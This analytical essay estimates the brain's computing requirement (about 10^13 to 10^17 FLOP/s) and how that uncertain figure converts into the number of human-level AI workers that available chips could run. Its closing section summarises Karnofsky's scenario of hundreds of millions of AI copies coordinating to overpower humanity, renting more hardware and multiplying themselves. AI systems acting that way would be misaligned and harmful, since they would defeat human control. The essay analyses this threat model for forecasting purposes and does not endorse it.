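If a synapse only adds its weight when a spike arrives, nearly all these updates do nothing. IBM researchers avoided them in a large 2009 simulation by updating neurons at every step but synapses only when a spike arrived. The updates would matter if something important inside a synapse kept changing between spikes, as in some models of learning, or if the brain depended on very fine timing throughout. Neurons in an owl's auditory system can detect timing differences of less than ten microseconds, but such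 precision may be confined to a few specialised circuits.

Dendrites may do some processing of their own. They can produce local spikes, and signals that arrive close together on one branch can have a different effect from the same signals spread across the cell. In one set of measurements on living animals, dendrites spiked five to ten times as often as cell bodies. If those spikes use scarce energy, they probably do something useful.

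Dario Amodei, who advised on Carlsmith's report, suggested why computation in dendrites might not add much to the estimate. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs and applies one threshold-like function, at a generous 10 FLOP, for a total of 1,010 FLOP. If the neuron instead has ten branches, each of which adds up 100 inputs and applies its own function before passing the result to the cell body, the total is 1,120 FLOP. Because a dendrite branches like a tree, it can't have more of these functions than inputs. Even with one function per input, the neuron would need only about twelve times as many FLOP as the simple one.

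But this argument assumes a program that already processes every input at every time step. The comparison changes if the program processes synaptic inputs only when spikes arrive. A neuron with 1,000 synapses that each receive one spike a second gets about one spike per millisecond, so at one FLOP per spike, its synapses require about one FLOP per millisecond. If the program must also evaluate 100 dendritic functions every millisecond, at just one FLOP each, the total rises about a hundredfold. Amodei's argument therefore supports Carlsmith's low estimate less than it first appears to. Several experts nevertheless expected a handful of dendritic subunits per neuron to be enough, and it may be possible to evaluate them less often.

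### A neural network for one neuron

Evidence for a high figure comes from David Beniaguev and colleagues, who in 2020 trained an artificial neural network to imitate a single cortical neuron. The network had to predict, to the millisecond, the voltage and spikes of a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell. Doing this accurately took seven layers with 128 channels each. When the researchers removed the effect of NMDA receptors, a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough. The difficulty therefore seems to come from the way these receptors make the cell respond to combinations of inputs.

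Carlsmith calculated the compute needed to run the large network. For each millisecond of simulated time, its first layer needs about 5.7 million multiply-add pairs, and the other six layers need 3.4 million more. He rounds this to 10 million pairs per millisecond, or 2×10^10 FLOP/s. Running one such network for each of 10^11 neurons would take 2×10^21 FLOP/s.

The first layer processes every synapse at every step, and a program could easily avoid most of that layer's computation by skipping the silent ones. The other layers would still require 3.4 million pairs per millisecond, so the total would fall only to about 7×10^20.

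A smaller network might do the same job. Beniaguev and colleagues described theirs as an upper limit and released their data so that others could look for smaller ones. Their network also imitated a computer model of a neuron, and the accuracy of that model is uncertain. The brain may not need such exact voltages and spike times.

A system can also be less capable than the program that predicts it. Forecasters need a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, for example, but a hurricane can't do everything a supercomputer can. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing a neuron's abilities directly by teaching a living neuron a task that a seven-layer network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be very strong evidence for the high figure. Paul Christiano, another of the report's advisers, was very sceptical that a single neuron could do it. Carlsmith treats the modelling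 result as a sign that neurons may be more complex than simple models allow, but gives it little weight on its own.

### Signals outside the standard picture

Neurons also communicate in ways that the spike count leaves out. For example, they release chemicals that spread through the surrounding tissue, and some have direct electrical connections with their neighbours. Other brain cells, called glia, also respond to neurons and influence them. Carlsmith thinks these signals probably wouldn't add much to an estimate that already goes up to 10^17 FLOP/s.

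Most of the brain's other signaling processes are slow, rare or imprecise. A nerve ending may need about 400 spikes to release one packet of a neuropeptide, a chemical that typically reaches many cells at once. Glia are about as numerous as neurons, but by one estimate a non-neuronal cell uses about 3% as much energy as a neuron. If each glial cell took as much compute to simulate as a neuron, the total would at most double.

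Direct electrical connections between neurons are the hardest to dismiss, because they are fast and work continuously. A program might have to update them every millisecond, while an ordinary synapse receives a spike about once a second at most. Electrical connections would therefore need to be at least a thousand times rarer than ordinary synapses to add no more computation. Carlsmith knows only that they are much less common. He discounts them mainly because neuroscientists seem to regard their role as minor, which is a weaker argument than his arguments for discounting glia and neuropeptides.

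### Dettmers's 10^21

Dettmers (2015), a machine-learning researcher, compared the brain with a type of artificial neural network and also arrived at about 10^21 FLOP/s. On that basis he thought a technological singularity, or runaway growth in machine intelligence, was unlikely this century. His calculation multiplies 86 billion neurons by 200 steps a second, 10,000 synapses per neuron and 250 dendritic branches per neuron. It also includes the five most recent steps for each synapse and for each branch:

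8.6×10^10 × 200 × (10,000 × 5) × (250 × 5) ≈ 1.1×10^21

Critics object that this estimate counts operations with no obvious purpose. Multiplying synapses by branches assumes a separate calculation for every pair, although each synapse sits on only one branch. A program could process each synapse once, combine the results on each branch, and then combine the branches. The operation counts would then be added rather than multiplied, so each neuron would need 10,250 operations per step instead of Dettmers's 2.5 million. The program could also keep a running record of each neuron's state and update it, rather than revisit every combination of recent steps. That would remove another factor of 25.

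With both changes, the total falls to about 2×10^17. If the program also processes a synapse only when a spike arrives, which happens once a second, the total falls to about 5×10^15, most of it for the branches. So Dettmers's counts of neurons, synapses and branches are compatible with Carlsmith's range, and Dettmers's much higher total comes from how he combined them. Dettmers considered 10^21 an underestimate, because it leaves out processes such as changes in gene activity. If he were right, the reference stock could run only about 20 brains.

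### The case for a lower figure

Simulating every neuron may be unnecessary. Neurons are noisy, and the brain often seems to represent one quantity with many of them, which reduces the noise by averaging. Researchers have found that about ten variables can describe the patterns of activity in local networks of thousands of neurons. Computer chips are far more reliable than neurons, so a program might be able to store those few variables and leave out most of the neurons. Carlsmith thinks this could greatly reduce the compute needed, and he put the idea at the top of his list for further study. He considers it plausible that less than 10^13 FLOP/s would be enough.

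Leaving out whole brain regions would save much less computation. A few people are born without a cerebellum, which normally holds about 80% of the brain's neurons, and some reports describe only mild effects on their intelligence. But the cerebellum accounts for only about 10% of the brain's mass and under 10% of its energy use. Some tasks, especially those that need fine movement, probably depend on it.

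Byrnes makes the most specific argument for a low figure. He gives 10^14 FLOP/s as "a very conservative upper bound" on the computing needed to run an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, after researchers have spent a few years making the software efficient. He prefers the estimate of 10^14 synapses, and he thinks 0.1 spikes a second is a better average than 1 because the neurons that fire fastest are small and have few of the synapses. He also thinks one FLOP per spike is enough, citing a paper in which the dendrites of cortical neurons do little more than simple logical operations, though he suspects they do other things as well.

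His inputs multiply to 10^13, so a limit of 10^14 leaves some room for error. He would also reduce the estimate by a further factor of perhaps 100, arguing that programmers who understood the brain's methods could write them directly into software without simulating neurons. He acknowledges that he doesn't justify the size of that factor. His limit is close to the 8.3×10^13 FLOP/s of an Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, and he gives a 75% chance that a single PC with that card would be enough.

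Byrnes's corrections to the synapse count and firing rate are well supported. He uses them to narrow Carlsmith's range for spikes arriving at synapses to between 10^13 and 10^14 a second, which lowers the upper end tenfold. The corrections don't affect firing decisions, for which Byrnes makes no separate allowance. Simulating those decisions with the Izhikevich model would alone take 10^15 FLOP/s, ten times his limit. His figure therefore depends on finding software that does the brain's work without simulating each neuron in that much detail.

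One reader who replied to Byrnes's post had spent a few months on the same question. Using different sources and a different approach from Carlsmith, the reader reached a similar estimate of about 10^15 FLOP/s, or slightly more, but less than 5×10^15. The reader thought that slow, complicated processes, such as chains of reactions between proteins, would hardly change the number. The comment doesn't include the calculation, so it only modestly supports 10^15.

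### How much confidence the range deserves

The synapse, firing and learning budgets all have an upper end of 10^17, and two of them start at 10^13. Carlsmith warns that his low and high figures are "neither principled nor fully independent", so these matches shouldn't be read as agreement between separate estimates. He began with one FLOP per spike and saw that 10 to 100 times as much would cover many of the possible complications. He then checked that common models of firing and learning fitted into the same range. He also rounded heavily. For instance, he thought that adding the three upper ends to get 3×10^17 would be misleadingly exact.

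Carlsmith's choice of experts may also have affected his result. He trained in philosophy and consulted more than 30 experts, but he didn't try to find a representative sample. He thinks the people he interviewed may have been more sympathetic to low estimates than the field as a whole. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on simulating whole brains, attendees favoured levels of detail that imply higher estimates, between 10^18 and 10^25 FLOP/s. However, they were also an unrepresentative group, and they were considering what it takes to copy a brain.

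Carlsmith's overall judgement also draws on other methods, including estimates from the retina and from the brain's energy use. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at under 10%. Both judgements are about the minimum required. It is easier to show that an amount is enough than to show that nothing smaller would work, so the evidence is better at ruling out very high requirements than very low ones.

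Someone could accept both probabilities and still think there was a 40% chance that the true requirement lies between 10^15 and 10^21 FLOP/s, a millionfold range.

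## Estimating the brain's computation by other routes

The synapse-based range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s depends on how much of a neuron's biology a program can leave out, which nobody knows. Carlsmith therefore tried three methods that don't need a model of the neuron. The functional method scales up from a part of the brain whose job a machine can already do. The limit method starts from the brain's energy supply, and the communication method starts from the signals brain cells send each other.

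### Scaling up from the retina

The retina, a thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, is one of the best-understood parts of the nervous system. Its output goes to the rest of the brain through about a million ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, treats each fibre as reporting an edge or a movement in one patch of the image. Robot vision programs took about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, and the retina seems to process about ten images a second:

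10^6 patches × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second

Moravec estimated that the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives his figure of 10^14. Even this ratio is uncertain, because he put the retina's weight at 0.02 grams while Sarpeshkar put it at 0.4 grams, which makes the ratio twenty times smaller. Moravec compared sizes rather than neuron counts because the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. Anders Sandberg objected that the two tissues have different structures, and preferred to compare neuron counts.

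Moravec's 10^9 figure for the retina covers only detecting edges and movement. The retina also anticipates where a moving object will be, adjusts to different light levels and suppresses vision during rapid eye movements. His whole-brain figure allows each neuron only 1,000 instructions a second, which he thought was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. He had in mind very efficient programs that would imitate groups of about a thousand neurons.

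Neural networks that predict the retina's actual spikes need far more computation. In 2019 Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained one on a salamander's ganglion cells. It uses about 2×10^10 FLOP to predict one second of activity, mostly in layers that many cells can share. If 2,500 cells share them, each cell needs about 10^7 FLOP/s and a million cells need 10^13. If only about ten cells share them, as in a typical experiment, the total for a million cells would be 200 times higher. In 2017 Eleanor Batty and colleagues used a different network for primate cells. Carlsmith calculates that it needs about 10^8 FLOP/s, so a whole retina of a million ganglion cells would need 10^14 if each cell required its own copy.

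The table scales both kinds of estimate up to the whole brain.

| Basis for scaling | Brain ÷ retina | From Moravec's 10^9 | From neural networks, 10^13 to 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10^3 to 10^4 | 10^12 to 10^13 | 10^16 to 10^18 |
| Energy use | 4×10^3 | 4×10^12 | 4×10^16 to 4×10^17 |
| Mass or volume | 4×10^3 to 10^5 | 4×10^12 to 10^14 | 4×10^16 to 10^19 |
| Synapses | 10^5 to 10^6 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10^18 to 10^20 |

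The last two columns differ by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000. Carlsmith would be surprised if the functions that Moravec left out accounted for the whole difference, and the networks may well be larger than they need to be. The salamander network takes in a 50-by-50-pixel black-and-white image. An image classifier using half as many FLOP/s can process ten colour images a second, each with sixty times as many input values, and it has to detect edges as part of the task. Carlsmith therefore treats the range of 10^16 to 10^20 as only weak evidence that the brain needs more than 10^17 FLOP/s.

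Scaling up also assumes that the rest of the brain resembles the retina. The retina probably learns less than other brain tissue and has less feedback between its cells, so it may need less computation for its size. Moravec argued instead that evolution may have packed more computation into the retina than into average brain tissue, because vision matters so much to survival.

### Scaling up from the visual cortex

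The visual cortex and image classifiers both recognise objects, and they seem to do it in partly similar ways. In 2019 Santiago Cadena and colleagues used a network trained on photographs to predict the activity of neurons in a monkey's primary visual cortex (V1), which handles early visual processing. The predictions captured about half of the variation in activity that the images could explain.

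Carlsmith starts with EfficientNet-B2, a classifier whose top five guesses include the right label for 95% of photographs, roughly the same rate as a person's. It uses 10^9 FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, so matching their pace takes 10^10 FLOP/s. He then guesses what share of the brain's capacity does equivalent work, and how many times more computation a classifier would need to be as good as a person.

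| Share of the brain doing equivalent work | Extra computation needed | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 10 times | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| 0.01% to 0.1% | 100 times | 10^15 to 10^16 |
| 0.003% to 0.03% | 1,000 times | 3×10^16 to 3×10^17 |

In the middle row, a classifier using 10^12 FLOP/s does between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of the brain's work, so the whole brain needs 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. The factor of 10 allows for the eye's higher resolution. The factor of 100 is the extra computation used by BiT-L, a larger network that performs better on unfamiliar photographs. Carlsmith says he pulled the factor of 1,000 "out of thin air".

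The share of the brain used to label pictures is even less certain, and Carlsmith compares estimating it to asking "what fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?" The visual cortex does much more than label pictures. In mice, for example, neurons in V1 respond to the animal's own movements as well as to what it sees.

He does suggest one way to base the share on measurements. In about half of the V1 neurons that Cadena's team recorded, the images explained around 28% of the variation in firing, and networks could predict about half of that 28%. Multiplying the three figures gives 7% of V1, or roughly 0.02% to 0.2% of the brain. The whole brain would then need 5×10^14 to 5×10^15 FLOP/s, using the middle allowance of 100 times more computation. But a network can predict some of a neuron's activity without performing the neuron's function, so 7% may be much too high or too low.

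The result also depends on the task. EfficientDet-D7, which locates several objects in an image instead of labelling the whole picture, uses 300 times as many FLOP per image as EfficientNet-B2. Other tasks give lower estimates. The engineer K. Eric Drexler estimated that a speech recognition system matched at least 0.1% of the brain with 10^9 FLOP/s, which implies at most 10^12 FLOP/s for the whole brain. By the same reasoning, a translation system that matched 1% of the brain with 10^11 FLOP/s implied 10^13. According to AI Impacts, Drexler concluded from several such comparisons that 10^15 FLOP/s exceeds the brain's basic functional capacity.

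### The energy limit

The brain runs on about 20 watts, and physics limits how much information a system can erase with that much power. Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whatever it was before. Two possible states become one, which lowers the computer's entropy, a measure of how many arrangements its parts could be in. Total entropy can't fall, so the computer has to release heat into its surroundings to raise their entropy by at least as much. The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum, now called Landauer's principle. It is k × T × ln 2 per bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. At the brain's 310 kelvins:

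1.38×10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3×10^-21 joules per bit

20 watts ÷ 3×10^-21 joules ≈ 7×10^21 bits per second

This is an upper limit on how fast the brain can erase bits, and the true rate is probably far lower. Some estimates of the brain's power use are closer to 10 watts, and perhaps 40% of its energy goes to upkeep. Digital computers use 10^5 to 10^6 times the theoretical minimum energy for each bit they erase. If the brain is similarly inefficient, its true rate could be millions of times lower than the limit.

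A limit on how many bits an ordinary computer can erase per second also limits its FLOP/s. An 8-bit operation takes in two numbers and outputs one, so it erases at least 8 bits unless the computer saves an input. An ordinary computer with the brain's energy supply and temperature could therefore do at most about 10^21 FLOP/s. Standard circuits for 8-bit multiplication erase at least 512 bits per multiplication, including the intermediate steps, which would lower the maximum to about 10^19 FLOP/s.

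But the brain may not erase information the way an ordinary computer does. A computation that keeps enough information to run backwards doesn't have to erase anything. For example, a computer that adds 58 and 23 and stores the 58 next to the answer, 81, can always recover the 23. In theory any computation can work this way, with some extra time and memory. If the brain computed like this, it could do work worth many FLOPs for each bit it erased, and matching it might take more than 7×10^21 FLOP/s. Using that number as a ceiling on the computation needed assumes that a single FLOP can replace whatever the brain accomplishes per bit erased. Carlsmith compares this to assuming an old bridge was made of brick and using the amount of mortar in it to estimate how many bricks a new one needs.

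The best support for the assumption is the large amount of energy brain cells use. The ATP a neuron burns for one spike supplies almost 10^11 times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. Paul Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least 10 ATP molecules to do work equivalent to one FLOP. The brain uses at most about 2×10^20 ATP molecules a second, so by his reasoning 2×10^19 FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain. This argument relies on a judgement about biology and hardly uses Landauer's principle. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computers, thought that some of the brain's processes might be close to reversible. Carlsmith still considers it very unlikely that matching the brain takes more than 7×10^21 FLOP/s.

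### Comparing signal traffic

Computers also have to move information between the parts that do the arithmetic. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* compares brains and computers by traversed edges per second (TEPS). This benchmark measures how fast a computer can follow the links in a huge random network. In the brain the links are synapses, and each spike through a synapse counts as following one:

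1.8 to 3.2×10^14 synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes per second = 1.8×10^13 to 6.4×10^14 TEPS

In November 2014, the American supercomputer Sequoia held the record at 2.3×10^13, so by this measure the best computers had already reached the bottom of the brain's range.

AI Impacts converted the result into FLOP/s using data from eight supercomputers, which performed about 1.9 billion TEPS for every trillion FLOP/s. If the same ratio held for brains, the brain would perform about 10^16 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s.

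The conversion allots about 500 FLOP to each spike through a synapse, five times Carlsmith's highest allowance. That number reflects supercomputer design rather than biology. Supercomputers can do far more arithmetic than they can use when following links, and researchers created the benchmark partly to draw attention to this imbalance. AI Impacts says it has not investigated whether the ratio is similar in brains, so the estimate of 10^16 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s could easily be too high.

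Christiano compared the brain's communication with that of a single chip, Nvidia's V100, and got 10^14 FLOP/s or less. The reasoning is that a chip's arithmetic capacity needs to match the amount of data it can move, since an excess of either would go unused. If a V100 can move information at least as well as a brain, its 10^14 FLOP/s may also be enough to do the brain's computation.

Christiano's figure is at least a hundred times lower than AI Impacts' lowest estimate. One likely reason is that data travels a few centimetres at most within a chip, but farther between the thousands of processors in a supercomputer. A better comparison would measure how much information the brain sends over each distance. Carlsmith hasn't checked either estimate in depth, though he thinks the method deserves more work.

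### Emulation and the median of 10^18

Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates of the computation needed to emulate a brain in software depend on the emulation's level of detail. The table shows five of the levels they considered.

| What the program tracks | Number tracked | Updates per second | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10^13 connections | 100 | 10^15 |
| Spiking neurons | 10^15 connections | 1,000 | 10^18 |
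| Electrical behaviour within each neuron | 10^15 compartments | 10,000 | 10^22 |
| Chemicals involved in metabolism | 10^18 quantities | 10,000 | 10^25 |
| Single molecules | 10^25 molecules | 10^15 | 10^43 |

The highest figure is 10^28 times the lowest, although every row describes the same brain. Computer chips show how much the detailed levels can overstate useful computation. A V100 has about 2×10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 cycles a second. Simulating it at one FLOP per transistor per cycle would take 2×10^19 FLOP/s, but the chip itself performs 10^14. A transistor-by-transistor simulation of the 6502, a much simpler processor, took about a million cycles on the computer running it for each cycle of the simulated chip. Someone who didn't know how these chips worked could overestimate their computing power by a factor of 100,000 or more.

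The same problem affects the median of 10^18 in Grace's count. AI Impacts took it from published figures that included some of these emulation estimates. A median also depends heavily on who compiled the list. Sandberg and Bostrom collected eleven estimates in operations per second, from about 10^12 to 10^28. If each range counts as its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, their median is Kurzweil's 2×10^16, one-fiftieth of AI Impacts' median.

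Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s is his own best guess for the type of brain model that best fits the evidence on neurons and synapses, not a median of published figures. Updating every synapse each millisecond would take about a thousand times as much computation as updating a synapse only when a spike arrives, about once a second. That difference could account for the gap between 10^15 and 10^18.

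### How independent the estimates are

Nearly all estimates of the computation needed to do the brain's work overlap with the synapse-based range. This supports the range less than it seems to, because most of the estimates span at least three orders of magnitude and would likely overlap with it even if the methods were poor.

Some of these methods also share inputs. AI Impacts' TEPS calculation multiplies synapses by firing rates, as the synapse-based method does, although AI Impacts described communication as a relatively independent check on estimates of computation. If the true firing rate were ten times higher, both results would rise tenfold. The visual cortex estimate doesn't use firing rates, but Carlsmith chose its main inputs himself, and someone who makes such guesses with another estimate in mind can easily end up close to it. The methods share advisers too. Dario Amodei suggested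 arguments for both the synapse-based and the visual cortex estimates, and Christiano supplied the V100 comparison and the argument from ATP.

Moravec's calculation is the most independent, at least when he scales from the retina to the whole brain by size, because it relies on the speed of robot vision programs rather than on synapse counts or firing rates. It supports the lower half of Carlsmith's range, provided that detecting edges and movement is most of what the retina does. Landauer's principle is also independent of neuroscience, but it only makes figures above about 10^22 FLOP/s implausible.

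Better models of the retina would help explain the gap between Moravec's 10^9 and the neural networks' 10^13 to 10^14. Researchers could look for the smallest network that still predicts ganglion cells accurately. An artificial retina would be a more direct test, because its users could report how well they see. The main obstacle to building one is connecting it to the optic nerve, and researchers in the field generally don't expect computation to be the difficulty.

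Comparing programs with whole animals would avoid guessing what share of a brain does a task. In 2020 Josh Merel and colleagues built a virtual rodent, a simulated body whose neural network learned to run, leap and rear. Real rats do much more than that, but if a program could match everything a rat does with 10^12 FLOP/s, that figure could be scaled up to a human brain. A rat has about 0.26% as many synapses as a person, so if computation grows in proportion to synapses, a human brain would need about 4×10^14 FLOP/s.

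## How the brain range carries into the number of workers

Most of the uncertainty in a worker count comes from the brain figure. Taking logarithms of N = C / b turns the division into a subtraction:

log N = log C − log b

Variance is a standard measure of spread. If the errors in C and b are unrelated, the variance of log N is the variance of log C plus the variance of log b. Variance grows with the square of a range's width, so the wider range contributes a disproportionate share of the variance in log N.

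Suppose that Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s is a 90% interval and that b is lognormal (its logarithm follows a bell curve) with a median of 10^15. The interval is four orders of magnitude wide. The errors in the compute stock were 1.0 to 1.4 orders, so 1.5 is a cautious allowance. The squares of the two widths are 16 and 2.25, so the brain figure accounts for 16 / 18.25, or about 88%, of the variance in the logarithm of the number of workers.

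The combined interval is √18.25, or about 4.3, orders of magnitude wide. The best guess for usable compute, 2×10^21 FLOP/s, gave 2 million workers at 10^15 FLOP/s each. With both sources of error included, the count runs from about 15,000 to 270 million. Knowing the compute stock exactly would reduce the ratio of top to bottom from about 19,000 to 10,000, while knowing b exactly would reduce it to about 32.

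Adding more chips doesn't narrow the range either, because it multiplies the high and low counts by the same factor. Estimates of 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s per brain give counts that differ by a factor of 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. If the stock of compute doubles every seven months, the lower count will take nearly eight years to reach today's higher count. At the slower pace of a factor of 2.5 a year, it will take about ten years.

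### Treating the inputs separately

If the inputs are independent, the ends of the synapse-based range are less likely than the middle. An estimate of 10^13 FLOP/s requires the lowest values for synapse count, firing rate and operations per spike, and 10^17 FLOP/s requires the highest values for all three.

A simple test is to treat each input as log-uniform, so that equal steps on a logarithmic scale are equally likely. The synapse count then varies over one order of magnitude (10^14 to 10^15), the firing rate over one (0.1 to 1 a second) and the FLOP per spike over two (1 to 100). The number of orders of magnitude by which b exceeds 10^13, called x, is the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1 and one between 0 and 2. For x up to 1, the chance of a sum no larger than x is x³ / 12. Setting this equal to 5% gives x = 0.84, and by symmetry the top 5% starts at 3.16.

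The 90% interval for b is therefore about 7×10^13 to 1.4×10^16 FLOP/s. With the reference stock of compute, that gives between 1.4 million and 290 million workers. The high count is about 200 times the low one, compared with 10,000 times for the full range. The brain figure still accounts for about 70% of the variance in the count.

The shape of the distributions makes little difference. Replacing each flat range with a bell curve whose 90% interval has the same width gives 1.2 million to 340 million workers. Whether the three inputs are independent matters much more. If they all rise and fall together, the 90% interval for b widens to between 1.6×10^13 and 6.3×10^16. If a brain with more synapses has a proportionally lower firing rate, as its energy supply might require, the interval shrinks to between 1.3×10^14 and 7.9×10^15.

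Two-thirds of the variance in this exercise comes from the FLOP per spike. An exact figure for the FLOP per spike would reduce the ratio of 200 to 23, while an exact synapse count would reduce it only to about 130. Better microscopes can improve the synapse count, but the FLOP per spike depends on how much biological detail a program can leave out.

### How far to trust the narrower interval

Carlsmith called the range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible and asked readers to hold the numbers lightly. He didn't offer it as a confidence interval. He also chose the ends of the range for FLOP per spike, and a log-uniform distribution gives no probability to values outside them. The narrower interval therefore describes the uncertainty that would remain if the method were sound and the true values lay within its input ranges.

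The exercise also omits the computation a program needs to determine when each neuron fires, which adds 10^15 FLOP/s with the Izhikevich model. Including this computation changes the range for the reference stock to 1.3 million to 19 million workers, lowering the upper end fifteenfold but hardly changing the lower end.

The whole method could also be wrong in either direction. Carlsmith notes that some people expect biological information processing to be extremely complex and efficient, or badly suited to digital computers, which would favour figures above 10^17 FLOP/s. But the brain had to grow from a limited genome, fit inside a skull and run on little energy, and evolution could never redesign it from scratch. Engineers don't work under those constraints, so they may be able to do the same tasks with less than 10^13 FLOP/s. Carlsmith finds the reasons to expect a lower figure stronger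 than the reasons to expect a higher one.

Even modest doubts about the method greatly widen the interval. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the three-input calculation is right, a 10% chance that b is between 10^11 and 10^13, and a 10% chance that it is between 10^17 and 10^21, with b distributed log-uniformly within each of those two ranges. The median stays at 10^15, but the 90% interval now runs from 10^12 to 10^19. With the reference stock of compute, that gives between 2,000 and 20 billion workers.

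The two outer probabilities are illustrative but not unreasonably high. Carlsmith's estimate of under 10% for figures above 10^21 FLOP/s is consistent with a chance of several per cent, whereas the four-order lognormal gives a chance of less than one in a million. The lognormal is a reasonable compromise for everyday use because it allows for some error in the method, but its far tails are unreliable.

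### The mean and the median

Averaging the possible counts gives a misleadingly large number. Suppose the brain is equally likely to perform 10^13, 10^15 or 10^17 FLOP/s. The reference stock then supports 2 billion, 20 million or 200,000 workers, and the mean is 673 million. Nearly all of that mean comes from the 2 billion case, and in the other two cases the count is less than a thirtieth of the mean.

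Under the four-order lognormal, the problem is worse. If σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the count, then:

mean ÷ median = e^(σ²/2)

Here σ is 2.8, so the mean is 1 billion workers, about 50 times the median of 20 million. The true count has a 92% chance of being below the mean. Brain figures under 10^13 FLOP/s have only a 5% probability but account for 88% of the mean, because dividing by a small brain figure gives a very large count.

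The result also depends on whether one averages the brain figures or the worker counts. The mean of b is about 5×10^16 FLOP/s, and dividing the reference stock by it gives 400,000 workers. Averaging the counts instead gives a number 2,500 times larger, with the same beliefs about b and the same chips.

The mean is also very sensitive to the assumed spread. The three-input calculation has the same median of 20 million, but its mean is 66 million, about a fifteenth of the lognormal's mean. The difference comes almost entirely from low values for the brain's FLOP/s, about which nobody has good evidence.

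In 2024, a group of forecasters estimated how many human-level AIs could run when such systems first appeared. They used several methods, including dividing available compute by the brain's FLOP/s, and made projections for years into the 2030s. The mean of all their estimates was 2.8 billion, but it fell to 61 million when the ten highest and ten lowest were excluded.

For most purposes, the median and the 90% interval are more informative than the mean. The mean can be justified when each additional worker is worth the same, since the expected value of the workforce then depends on the expected number of workers. That assumption is hard to defend across this range, because the first 20 million AI workers would take the most valuable tasks, and another 2 billion would soon run short of laboratories, machines and customers. On the reference stock, a good summary would be "20 million workers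 at peak chip speed, with a 90% interval of 200,000 to 2 billion from the brain figure alone".

### The brain figure at which a conclusion fails

People who cite a worker count usually want to show that AI workers would outnumber some group of people. If the group has T members and global AI compute is C, the conclusion holds if the brain's FLOP/s, b, is below C / T. Judging how likely b is to be that low is often easier than estimating how many workers there would be.

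The table gives this limit for four groups. The first is the tens of thousands of people who work on the software of the most advanced AI systems, for which the table uses a size of about 30,000. The last column uses the four-order lognormal.

| People to match | Limit for OpenAI's chips, 1.7×10^21 FLOP/s | Limit for the reference stock, 2×10^22 FLOP/s | Chance that the reference stock is enough |
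|---|---|---|---|
| AI software researchers, 30,000 | 5.7×10^16 | 6.7×10^17 | 99% |
| US armed forces with reserves, 2 million | 8.5×10^14 | 10^16 | 79% |
| US full-time workers, 135 million | 1.3×10^13 | 1.5×10^14 | 25% |
| World's working-age population, 5 billion | 3.4×10^11 | 4×10^12 | 2% |

For the smallest and largest groups, the dispute about the brain's FLOP/s hardly matters. At any figure in Carlsmith's range, the world's chips could run more AI workers than there are AI software researchers, but fewer than there are people of working age. A better brain estimate would be most useful for groups in the middle, as would attention to working hours. Because the instances never stop working, the limits would be 4.2 times higher if the aim were to match the labour of US full-time workers, and the chance of doing so would rise from 25% to 43%.

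These limits all assume that chips run at peak speed. If usable compute is a tenth of the reference stock, each limit for the world's chips falls tenfold. The chance of matching the number of AI software researchers is then 93%, and the chance of matching the number of US full-time workers drops to 7%.

### Karnofsky's several hundred million copies

Karnofsky (2022) argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems no more capable than people could still overpower humanity if they worked together against it. He thought their numbers and resources could be enough, whereas earlier writers had mostly imagined a superintelligence that would invent new weapons or manipulate everyone. In his example, a developer creates a system around 2036 that can do anything a person can do working remotely from a computer. The developer can then use the computing power that trained the system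 to run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

The calculation is in a footnote. Karnofsky assumed that training takes 10^30 FLOP and that each copy runs on 10^14 FLOP/s:

10^30 FLOP ÷ 10^14 FLOP/s = 10^16 seconds ≈ 317 million years

Karnofsky took both inputs from the plausible range in a report by Ajeya Cotra, who used brain-based estimates to forecast when developers could train transformative AI. He assumed that running a copy takes a tenth of the compute in her central estimate, and that the training run uses ten times her central estimate of the training compute available in 2036. With her central figures for both, the same division gives only about 3 million copy-years. But he noted that her central assumptions also imply that such a system would arrive later and take more compute to train, which would increase the number of copies.

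Because the calculation starts from a total number of operations, it doesn't depend on how long training takes. Running all the copies for one year would take 3.2×10^22 FLOP/s, about one and a half times the reference stock. If the developer had done the training in 100 days, its cluster could run more than a billion copies at once.

Karnofsky wrote that the several hundred million copies would be more than 1,000 times as numerous as the employees of Intel or Google, more than 100 times as numerous as the US armed forces with their reserves, and equal to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. Even at 10^17 FLOP/s per copy, there would be 317,000 copies, about as many as the staff of a very large company. The copies would outnumber the US armed forces unless b exceeded 1.6×10^16. They would match the world's working-age population only if b were below about 6×10^12, which is under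 the bottom of Carlsmith's range and well under Karnofsky's figure.

He regarded the several hundred million as a starting point. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware, and look for ways to run more of themselves on the same chips. A higher brain figure therefore delays his scenario more than it rules it out. At 10^14 FLOP/s per copy, the population needs about four doublings to reach 5 billion, which would take a little over two years at one doubling every seven months. At 10^15 it would take more than four years, and at 10^17 about eight. The AIs' own research might shorten any of these periods, but people would have more time to notice and respond if growth started from a few hundred thousand copies.

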